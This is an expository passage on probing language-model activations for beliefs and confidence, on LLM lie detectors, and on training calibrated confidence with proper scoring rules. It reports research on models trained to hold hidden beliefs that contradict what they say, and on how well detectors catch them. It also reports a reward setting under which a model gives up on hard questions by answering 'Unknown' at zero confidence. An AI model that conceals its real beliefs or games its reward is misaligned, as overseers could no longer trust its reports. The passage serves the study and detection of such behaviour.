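Herrmann and Levinstein list four conditions for calling an internal state a belief, and a state can meet each of them to varying degrees.

- Accuracy: the readings should mostly be right on subjects where the model ought to be well informed, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. A probe that only detected the word "not" would fail, since it would be right about half the time.
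- Coherence: the readings should roughly obey the probability axioms, cover combinations of statements, and stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. A probe that gave 0.9 to both "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" would fail.
- Uniformity: one method of reading the state should work for every subject. A probe would fail if a high reading meant "true" for statements about cities and "false" for statements about plants.
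- Use: the model should rely on the state when it chooses its output. A probe would fail if researchers could change the state it reads without affecting anything the model writes.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people have plenty of false beliefs, because an interpreter has to start somewhere. Someone learning an unknown language starts with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. A probe that works on easy questions might later reveal false beliefs about harder ones. But easy questions have settled answers, and a settled truth is usually also easy to check online and accepted by scientists, so a probe could be detecting either of those properties instead of truth.

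### A search without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's knowledge without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, has four steps:

1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Feed both versions to the model and record the activations at the last token of each.
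3. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. This is meant to remove the difference between the two words and leave the difference between true and false answers.
4. Choose the probe's weights to minimise a loss, averaged over all the questions. If the probe gives the two versions the readings p and q, the loss is

(1 − p − q)² + (the smaller of p and q)².

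The first term is zero when the readings add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that makes the first zero by returning 0.5 for everything.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions. On the five models that hadn't already trained on most of the questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with the correct labels. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage the models to imitate the errors. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% without lowering the probe's accuracy on that model.

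The probe's readings for a statement and its negation add up to about 1 because the loss penalises any other total, so the sum is not evidence that the model has coherent beliefs. The probe would be just as coherent if it gave 1 to every "Yes" version and 0 to every "No" version, regardless of the question.

The readings aren't credences either. At best, the method shows which of two answers a model favours. Readings of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while readings of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes every pair towards 0 and 1, however uncertain the model may be. The unsquared distance score had the same fault, since it rewarded a forecaster with credence 0.6 for claiming to be certain.

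### Failures on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this method and another by Azaria and Mitchell, who trained probes on statements labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann took activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers.

Probes trained on labeled statements about other subjects, such as animals and cities, correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts. But the training statements contained few negations. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the same kind of probe was right only 37% to 41% of the time. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so these probes seem to have taken some account of it, but not enough. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific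 facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

The probes trained without labels had an accuracy of 50% to 57%. The loss doesn't determine whether a high reading means true or false, so the convention is to use whichever interpretation gives the higher accuracy, which makes 50% the lowest possible figure. At layer 56 the loss was almost zero (0.003). The average reading was 0.990 for statements without a negation and 0.012 for negated ones, although about half of each were true. The probe had mostly learned to detect "not", even though Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted the averages as Burns and colleagues did.

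Removing that difference more effectively might not be enough. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most prominent feature in the activations need not be knowledge. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that requiring probabilities to sum to 1 is too weak a test to single out truth. For example, "this is true and commonly believed" and "this is false or not commonly believed" also have probabilities that sum to 1, so a probe for popular truths would pass.

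LLaMA could still have beliefs despite these results. The relevant state might be in another layer, at another token, or spread out in a way these probes can't detect. Levinstein and Herrmann think a model could well track the truth, because doing so would help it predict text.

### Negation, personas and hidden beliefs

Later work suggests that results depend heavily on which layer is probed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains probes on simple statements without negations and applies them to the negated versions. From layer 4 onwards, the probes are almost perfect on the simple statements. In layers 4 to 10, their AUC on the negated statements is about 0, so they almost always rank false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe ranks the negated statements correctly. One plausible explanation is that the early layers represent the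 underlying claim before they combine it with "not". Someone who probed only layer 6 would wrongly conclude that the model had no general representation of truth.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and suggests that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. It tests this by comparing Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six topics.

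Even if a probe passes the negation test, it is unclear whose beliefs it reads. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 answers. They applied eight existing probes, and many failed to flag the falsehoods. The probes did particularly badly at separating correct from incorrect answers by the same character, which is harder because recognising the character isn't enough. A probe that follows the character's opinions may be reading what the character would accept, and the model may have no opinion of its own.

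The ideal test of whether a probe reads beliefs uses a model whose beliefs are already known. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, came close by training 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Cooney confirmed the beliefs by reading the models' step-by-step reasoning and checking that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. Four lie detectors, two of them probes, had worked on 31 models that lied because a prompt gave them a reason to, and had worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, both probes and a detector based on token probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers).

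The comparison favours that judge because Cooney also used written reasoning to establish what the models believed, so a belief that never appeared in the reasoning would not have counted. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

### Changing the state and watching the answers

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by altering that state. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They showed the model trivia questions with its own answers and asked how confident it was in each. The important state was at the line break just after the answer, before the model gave its rating.

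In one experiment, researchers copied the activations at the line break from a question on which the model had low confidence into one on which it had high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying from another high-confidence question caused much less disruption. Copying the activations of the next token had no comparable effect in either case.

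However, probes could also read the model's confidence, and whether its answer was correct, from that next token. So information can be present in a place where changing it doesn't affect the answer. A study that used only probes would have counted both tokens as carrying the model's confidence, but only one of them meets the use condition.

Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while token probabilities explained 10%, so the state there isn't just a copy of the token probabilities. This experiment shows that the state affects the model's stated confidence, but the state might not affect how the model acts.

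In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 500 multiple-choice questions and let it decline to answer. Beforehand, they had averaged its activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred its best answer to declining, and subtracted the average for 25 questions where the preference was weak. Adding this difference to the model's activations should raise its confidence, and subtracting the difference should lower confidence. Gemma declined 7.0% of the questions with the strongest boost and 66.5% with the strongest reduction.

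This is a large effect, but the experiment may not have isolated confidence. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by how much the model preferred answering to declining, so the boost may push it towards answering without making it more confident. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But they measured the shift partly by the probability of the token for declining. The model declines when that token is the most probable one, so their measure of confidence is close to a measure of the decision it is meant to explain.

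Another part of the study avoids this problem. The researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence in its answers when it couldn't decline, then gave it the option to decline. The earlier confidence predicted which questions it declined far better than question difficulty did, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%. This result doesn't involve activations, so it supports the behavioural account as much as the representational one.

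The confidence the models stated in words also helped predict when they would decline, even after controlling for token probabilities. Gemma's activations contained information that neither measure captured. The internal state may therefore have several parts, and a single number might summarize it only roughly.

### Comparing probes with stated probabilities

Many studies report just the AUC, which depends only on how a probe ranks statements. A probe that returned 0.51 for every truth and 0.50 for every falsehood would have a perfect AUC. But its readings couldn't be compared with a forecaster's report under the Brier score, because nobody would know what probability 0.51 stood for. That comparison needs a calibrated probe, whose readings match how often the statements are true.

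Some recent probes are fairly well calibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast world events, and two general models. Each model answered open-ended questions about the future and stated how likely its answer was to be right. The researchers trained probes to estimate the same probability. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the estimated probability and the share of answers that were right, across groups of answers with similar probabilities.

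| Model | AUC, probe | AUC, stated | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probes had a lower calibration error for all three models. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage in ranking was no longer statistically clear after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the reasoning had already revealed the answer.

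For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe and the stated probabilities ranked the answers equally well. When the model stated about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 0.75, it was right 44% of the time. A conversion table built from the same record of outcomes, turning 0.93 into 0.70 and 0.75 into 0.44, would give most of the probe's benefit without looking inside the model. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the activations encode better probabilities than the model states.

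A test on competition mathematics gave a similar result. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to give calibrated confidence, the probe ranked the model's answers better than any measure based on its output, with an AUC of 0.93 against 0.87. But the model's stated confidence, after a correction of this kind, had a lower calibration error than the probe, at 0.125 against 0.143.

The type of probe also affects calibration. On Eternis-Forecaster, probes that gave more weight to some tokens than to others ranked answers well but were consistently overconfident. Probes that measured how activations vary together ranked them about as well and were much better calibrated. Two probes can therefore return different probabilities from the same activations, and neither probability is obviously the model's own credence.

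*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar advantage for probes in models that reason before answering. A linear probe placed between the reasoning and the answer was much better calibrated than the stated confidence, including on question sets it hadn't been trained on. But at picking the best of several answers to the same question, the probe did about as well as a majority vote and far worse than a perfect judge would.

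#### Whether the gap is a misreport

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, interpret gaps like these as the model's failure to report information it already has. In one of the three families of small models they studied, a probe's readings correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered each question correctly over 50 attempts. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, which Miao and Ungar take as evidence that the model stores its chance of being right separately from the confidence it expresses.

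Two probes whose directions are at right angles can still give the same readings. For example, if two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first will always agree with a probe that reads only the second. The angle alone therefore doesn't show that a model holds two separate opinions.

Miao and Ungar also took the difference between activations under prompts that produced high and low stated confidence, and added it to the model's activations at various strengths while the model rated its confidence. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence ranged from 19% to 88%, compared with 49% without the change. The direction for stated confidence therefore affects the report, though it tracks accuracy poorly. The other direction tracks accuracy, but they did not show that the model uses it. Neither direction has been shown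 to meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

A model's stated confidence may not be a graded report. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) finds that, in the models and task it studies, the stated number works as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible. A probe could tell whether the model was calculating from corrupted input, but the paper warns that decoding such a state isn't the same as predicting what the model will do.

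Levinstein and Herrmann explain the problem with a story about an uncle who gives stock tips and is always wrong. His nephew makes excellent forecasts by reversing every tip. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's tips, but they aren't his opinions, and he buys stocks on his own bad advice. A probe uses a model's activations as the nephew uses the tips. It is usually trained with a strictly proper score, such as the logarithmic score, so it learns to return the probability that a statement is true given the activations. The score doesn't reward matching the model's credence.

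Dies and colleagues allow for false beliefs in the model by counting a statement as believed whenever their probe classifies it as true, even if it is false. But they trained and calibrated the probe on correct labels, so a misclassified statement may reflect an error in the probe and not a false belief in the model.

Suppose a woman has credence 0.75 in each of a series of claims, of which 44% are true, and she reports 0.75 each time. A scanner trained to predict the outcomes from her brain activity would return 0.44. She is overconfident, but her reports are honest, and a strictly proper score would have elicited the same numbers. The gap between 0.75 and 0.44 for Eternis-Forecaster could also be due to honest overconfidence.

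To read the model's own credence, a researcher would have to fit the probe's scale to the model's choices instead of to the truth. When the reading for a claim is 0.7, the model should then buy a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true at any price up to 0.70. Changing the model's internal state so that the reading falls to 0.4 should lower its highest price to 0.40. A mismatch between this reading and the model's stated probability would be much better evidence of a misreport than a mismatch with a probe fitted to the truth.

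## Experiments that train models with scoring rules

The Brier score gives a forecaster a reason to report the opinion she already has about tomorrow's weather. To train a neural network with such a score, a program repeatedly computes the loss on the network's output and adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower it. The network doesn't choose what to report. Elicitation aims to reveal a credence without changing it, but training changes the system that produces the answer, so the trained network's answer needn't match anything the network held beforehand.

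### What a network learns from a strictly proper score

Suppose a network can't tell ten training questions apart, so it has to give them all the same output x, and the true answer to seven of them is yes. Its total Brier loss is

7(1 − x)² + 3x² = 10(x − 0.7)² + 2.1.

The loss is lowest at x = 0.7, where it is 2.1. It would be 2.5 for an output of 0.5 and 3 for an output of 1.

The same holds for every strictly proper score. If the answer is yes to a fraction f of the questions in such a group, the average loss for output x is f·g₁(x) + (1 − f)·g₀(x). A forecaster with credence f would expect the same loss, so strict propriety makes x = f the only best output. But here f is a frequency in the training data, not anyone's degree of belief. A network with random weights has the same optimum as one that starts with firm opinions, so reaching it is no evidence that the network had a belief before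 training.

The optimum depends on which questions the network can tell apart. If a larger network can separate the ten questions into five whose answers are all yes and five with two yes answers, its best outputs are 1 and 0.4, and its total loss falls to 1.2. A network that memorises all ten answers has zero loss, although it may do badly on new questions. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that an answer is already right or wrong once a model has given it, so the model can be uncertain only because its information or computing power is limited.

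### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model produces answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the ten questions, a model that says yes with probability x gets an average reward of 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x), which is highest when it always says yes (x = 1). The unsquared distance score also favored the extreme answer.

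*SanSi* (2026) and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describe models that return a probability for each option on a list. Both discuss a correction that subtracts from the reward the probability the model gave to the option it picked. If yes is correct 70% of the time, a correct pick earns 1 before the correction, and the model gives yes a probability of 0.9, then picking yes earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average and picking no earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so training shifts probability from yes to no. The shift stops when the probability of yes reaches 0.7, where both options earn 0 on average. On average, this reward changes the model in the direction that lowers its Brier score.

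In three pairs of runs with *SanSi*, the corrected reward gave an average calibration error of 0.076, compared with 0.093 for ordinary training on labelled answers. Accuracy was close to 72% for both. The gain in calibration is small, and *Narrow Decision Models* notes that when the right answer is known, training directly on a proper score reaches the same optimum with less random variation.

A further problem arises when the model writes its own answer and then a confidence in it. A weather forecaster can't make it rain, but this model chooses the answer that its confidence is about. If its best answer has a 60% chance of being right, an honest confidence of 0.6 has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 loses nothing. Damani and colleagues therefore add a reward for being right:

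Reward = c − (q − c)²,

where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that has a chance p of being right and says so expects to earn p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, trained on four sets of questions. When the model was rewarded only by the Brier score or only by the logarithmic score, with no separate reward for correctness, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four. Another test kept the reward for correctness but doubled the Brier term. A model that has probability p of being right, and reports p as its confidence, then has an expected reward of 2p² − p. This is negative when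 p is below one half, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on hard questions, and some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On questions with some of the source material missing, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. With the Brier term at its normal weight, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of that of the model rewarded only for correctness.

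In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) applied the same combined reward to a newer Qwen model and other tasks. The table compares the combined reward with the correctness reward alone.

| Study and task | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, with Brier term | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with Brier term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damani and colleagues, questions with missing sources | 0.37 | 0.03 | 63.0% | 62.1% |
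| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Puri and colleagues, medical diagnosis | 0.34 | 0.02 | 50% | 55% |
| Puri and colleagues, questions with missing sources | 0.48 | 0.13 | 19% | 17% |
| Puri and colleagues, programming | 0.56 | 0.53 | 29% | 27% |

Accuracy barely fell, and calibration improved a lot except on programming. Before this training, the model Damani and colleagues used had a calibration error of 0.53 on the questions with missing sources and 0.39 on mathematics.

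A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 20% of the time and always outputs 0.2 is perfectly calibrated. By the frequency argument, 0.2 is also its best output if it can't tell them apart. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training with a reward equivalent to the one above sharply reduced calibration error and slightly raised accuracy, but the Qwen model ended up giving mostly low confidences, while a Llama model used a wider range.

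Good calibration also doesn't require a model to report on itself. Damani and colleagues trained a second network to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right, and the second network's calibration error on the questions with missing sources was 0.07. Like the nephew in Levinstein and Herrmann's story, this network made forecasts from answers it had not produced.

The results on unfamiliar questions look more like elicitation. On six question sets not used in training, the model with the Brier term had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.40 before training. Stating lower numbers everywhere could explain the drop in calibration error, but not the rise in AUC from 0.54 to 0.68. Training may have connected the stated number to information the model already had, or it may have taught the model some general signs that an answer is unreliable.

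All strictly proper scores are optimized by reporting the true probability, but training usually stops short of that optimum, so the shape of the score affects the result. One reward that Tan and colleagues tested gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. For a model that is right 70% of the time, saying 0.9 lowers this expected reward by 0.13 and saying 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05, whereas under the Brier score the loss is 0.04 in both cases. Rewards that penalize overstatement more heavily mostly did produce less overconfident models. On one set of mathematics problems, however, this reward cut accuracy on the easy questions from 53% to 33%, although in theory it gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly.

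### Coherence after score-based training

Training on a proper score doesn't guarantee coherence, even at the optimum. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, imagines texts in which half the authors assert a claim and half deny it. Suppose that 70% of those who assert it write formally, and 70% of those who deny it write informally. Language models train on the logarithmic score, so the best output for the claim is 0.7 after a formal prompt and 0.3 after an informal one. An opponent can sell the model a ticket on the claim at 0.70 in formal language and buy one back at 0.30 in informal language, for a profit of 0.40 whether or not the claim is true.

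Each output matches the right frequency for its group, but the outputs differ because the two styles put the same claim into different groups. A user's choice of style isn't evidence about whether the claim is true, though Dragonevskiy accepts that it is evidence about the author. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the difference, because the loss doesn't compare the model's answers in the two styles.

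Few experiments have checked whether a model's credences are coherent after training with a scoring rule. Damani and colleagues asked their models the same question repeatedly, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. The model trained with the Brier term had totals close to 1 on the kind of question it had trained on. On other kinds its totals went above 1, though by less than those of the model rewarded only for correctness.

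Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, used the same reward to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 50,000 questions drawn from news reports, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. The outcomes were already known, but they happened after, or close to, the end of the period covered by the model's other training data. They report large improvements in the consistency of the model's long-term forecasts and in its accuracy and calibration.

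Dragonevskiy's results are less encouraging. He trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge simple facts, using the logarithmic score. Its accuracy on facts it hadn't seen rose from 55% to 83%, but its incoherence didn't fall. For a typical statement and its negation, an opponent with a total stake of 1 could be sure of winning 0.24 before training and 0.28 afterwards. Adding a Brier loss on statements of known truth and their negations cut this to 0.12. It didn't narrow the gap between the model's answers to Russian and English versions of the same question, where the average sure profit was 0.14 with the Brier loss and 0.12 without it.

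Li and colleagues found the closed model Jev to be somewhat incoherent, but this finding doesn't settle the matter because Jev's developer hasn't published the training method. The developer says only that it trained Jev for calibrated decisions.

### Training against a Dutch book

Dragonevskiy also made coherence part of the loss. During training, a program finds the most profitable Dutch book in a limited class, and the model's loss goes up by the amount the program would win. One type of book pairs a statement with its negation and wins half the gap between the sum of their probabilities and 1. The other pairs the Russian and English versions of a question and wins half the difference between the two answers.

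Over four runs, this cut the average profit on negations from 0.237 to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for control models trained only on facts. But accuracy on new facts averaged 79%, compared with 86% for the control models, and two of the four runs went badly wrong. Dragonevskiy found that models could escape the penalty by giving every statement 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

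This doesn't contradict de Finetti's dominance theorem, because the penalty is the same for every coherent pair. Suppose a model gives Ruth's credences, 0.6 to a statement and 0.7 to its negation, and the statement is true. Moving to the nearest coherent pair would lower the model's Brier loss, as it did Ruth's. Moving to 0 for the statement and 1 for its negation would also leave the opponent no profit, but it would raise the loss from 0.65 to 2.

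Dragonevskiy then combined the penalty with the Brier loss on statements of known truth. Over ten runs, the typical profit on negations was 0.0015 and the average profit across languages was 0.041, both well below the profits with the Brier loss alone. Accuracy was 85%, slightly higher than for the models trained only on facts, and eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. The method also worked on a Phi model, which is from a different family. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same settings, accuracy fell to 51% in one of four runs. This did not happen in four later runs with adjusted settings.

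These experiments have one author and no outside review. Dragonevskiy recorded his success criteria in dated files before each run, but not in an independent registry. His test statements came from the same templates as the training statements, apart from one new way of phrasing a negation, so the results don't show what would happen in ordinary conversation.

A model can become coherent and still be wrong. Dragonevskiy notes that no logical bet can exploit a "coherent flat-earther". The model can learn about the world only from the part of the loss that uses known answers, so the method works best where the trainer least needs the model's opinion.

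Adjusting a model's answers afterwards to make them coherent has also had mixed results. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a forecaster that adjusts its probabilities to remove opportunities for sure profit. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rule used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. Dragonevskiy moved an untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, which raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on negation pairs and lowered it by 3.3 points on paraphrases of the same statement.

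A model's Brier loss and accuracy can both fall. Suppose a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.6 in one wording and 0.2 in another. Moving both to 0.4 cuts the total loss from 0.80 to 0.72, but accuracy drops from one out of two to zero because both probabilities are now below one half.

### Models that output sets or intervals

Puri and colleagues also trained a model to write three answers at once, each with its own confidence, such as tuberculosis 0.4, pneumonia 0.3 and bronchitis 0.3. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier loss on the three confidences. In medical diagnosis, where more than one answer can count as correct, the model averaged 0.77 correct answers per set of three, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by the single-answer model. The first answer in the set was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer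 model.

Each confidence in a list like this is an exact number, so the list isn't an imprecise credence. The Brier loss on each confidence is lowest when it equals the frequency with which such answers are correct. On the questions with missing sources, the three confidences tended to add up to 1, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The probability axioms allow a total of 1, so these lists were coherent but much too confident. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a habit that the model had before training and that the reward did not remove.

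Interval outputs raise a harder problem, because a numerical loss can't make their width reflect the amount of evidence. Suppose a network can output [p, q] for the ten questions, and the loss is g₁(p, q) or g₀(p, q), depending on the answer. The average loss is 0.7 g₁(p, q) + 0.3 g₀(p, q), which depends on the data only through the frequency 0.7. The best interval is therefore the same whether the network has seen seven cases out of ten or 700,000 out of a million. This holds even if the loss is discontinuous.

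The meaning of the interval's width depends on the loss. The rule that scores the better end of the interval and penalises width would train the network to output exactly 0.7 in both cases, which is false precision when there are only ten questions. Konek's score, with the penalties used earlier, would train it to output about [0.59, 0.79] in both. The lexicographic score elicits both ends from a gamma-maximin forecaster, but it would still train the network to set both ends to 0.7, because training minimises average loss rather than the worst-case loss over a credal set.

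Some methods do not score intervals, so no loss rewards a narrow one. According to Dragonevskiy, the "credal" language models of Manchingal and colleagues (2026) get their intervals after training, by comparing several versions of a model with different small add-ons. But if every version reached the optimum on the same data and could tell the same questions apart, they would all output the same frequency and the interval would shrink to a point. The interval's width therefore reflects differences in how training went, which may or may not track the evidence.

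Disagreement between data sources is a more promising basis for an interval. If the answer is yes to 60% of the questions in one source and 80% in another, a developer who doesn't know which source resembles the user's situation has some reason to report both figures. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* cites Singh and colleagues (2024), who train a collection of predictors in advance for this kind of case and let the user choose among them.

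Dragonevskiy proposes training a model to give intervals directly but hasn't tried it yet. The model would quote a buying price and a selling price for each claim. A proper score would push the two prices together, while opponents would profit from prices that were incoherent or more precise than the record of known answers justified. He conjectures that the gap between the prices would settle at the uncertainty left by the evidence, and that in a simple case it would equal the width of a standard Bayesian interval. That width shrinks as observations accumulate, so the opponents' winnings would have to depend on the number of known answers as well as the share that were yes.
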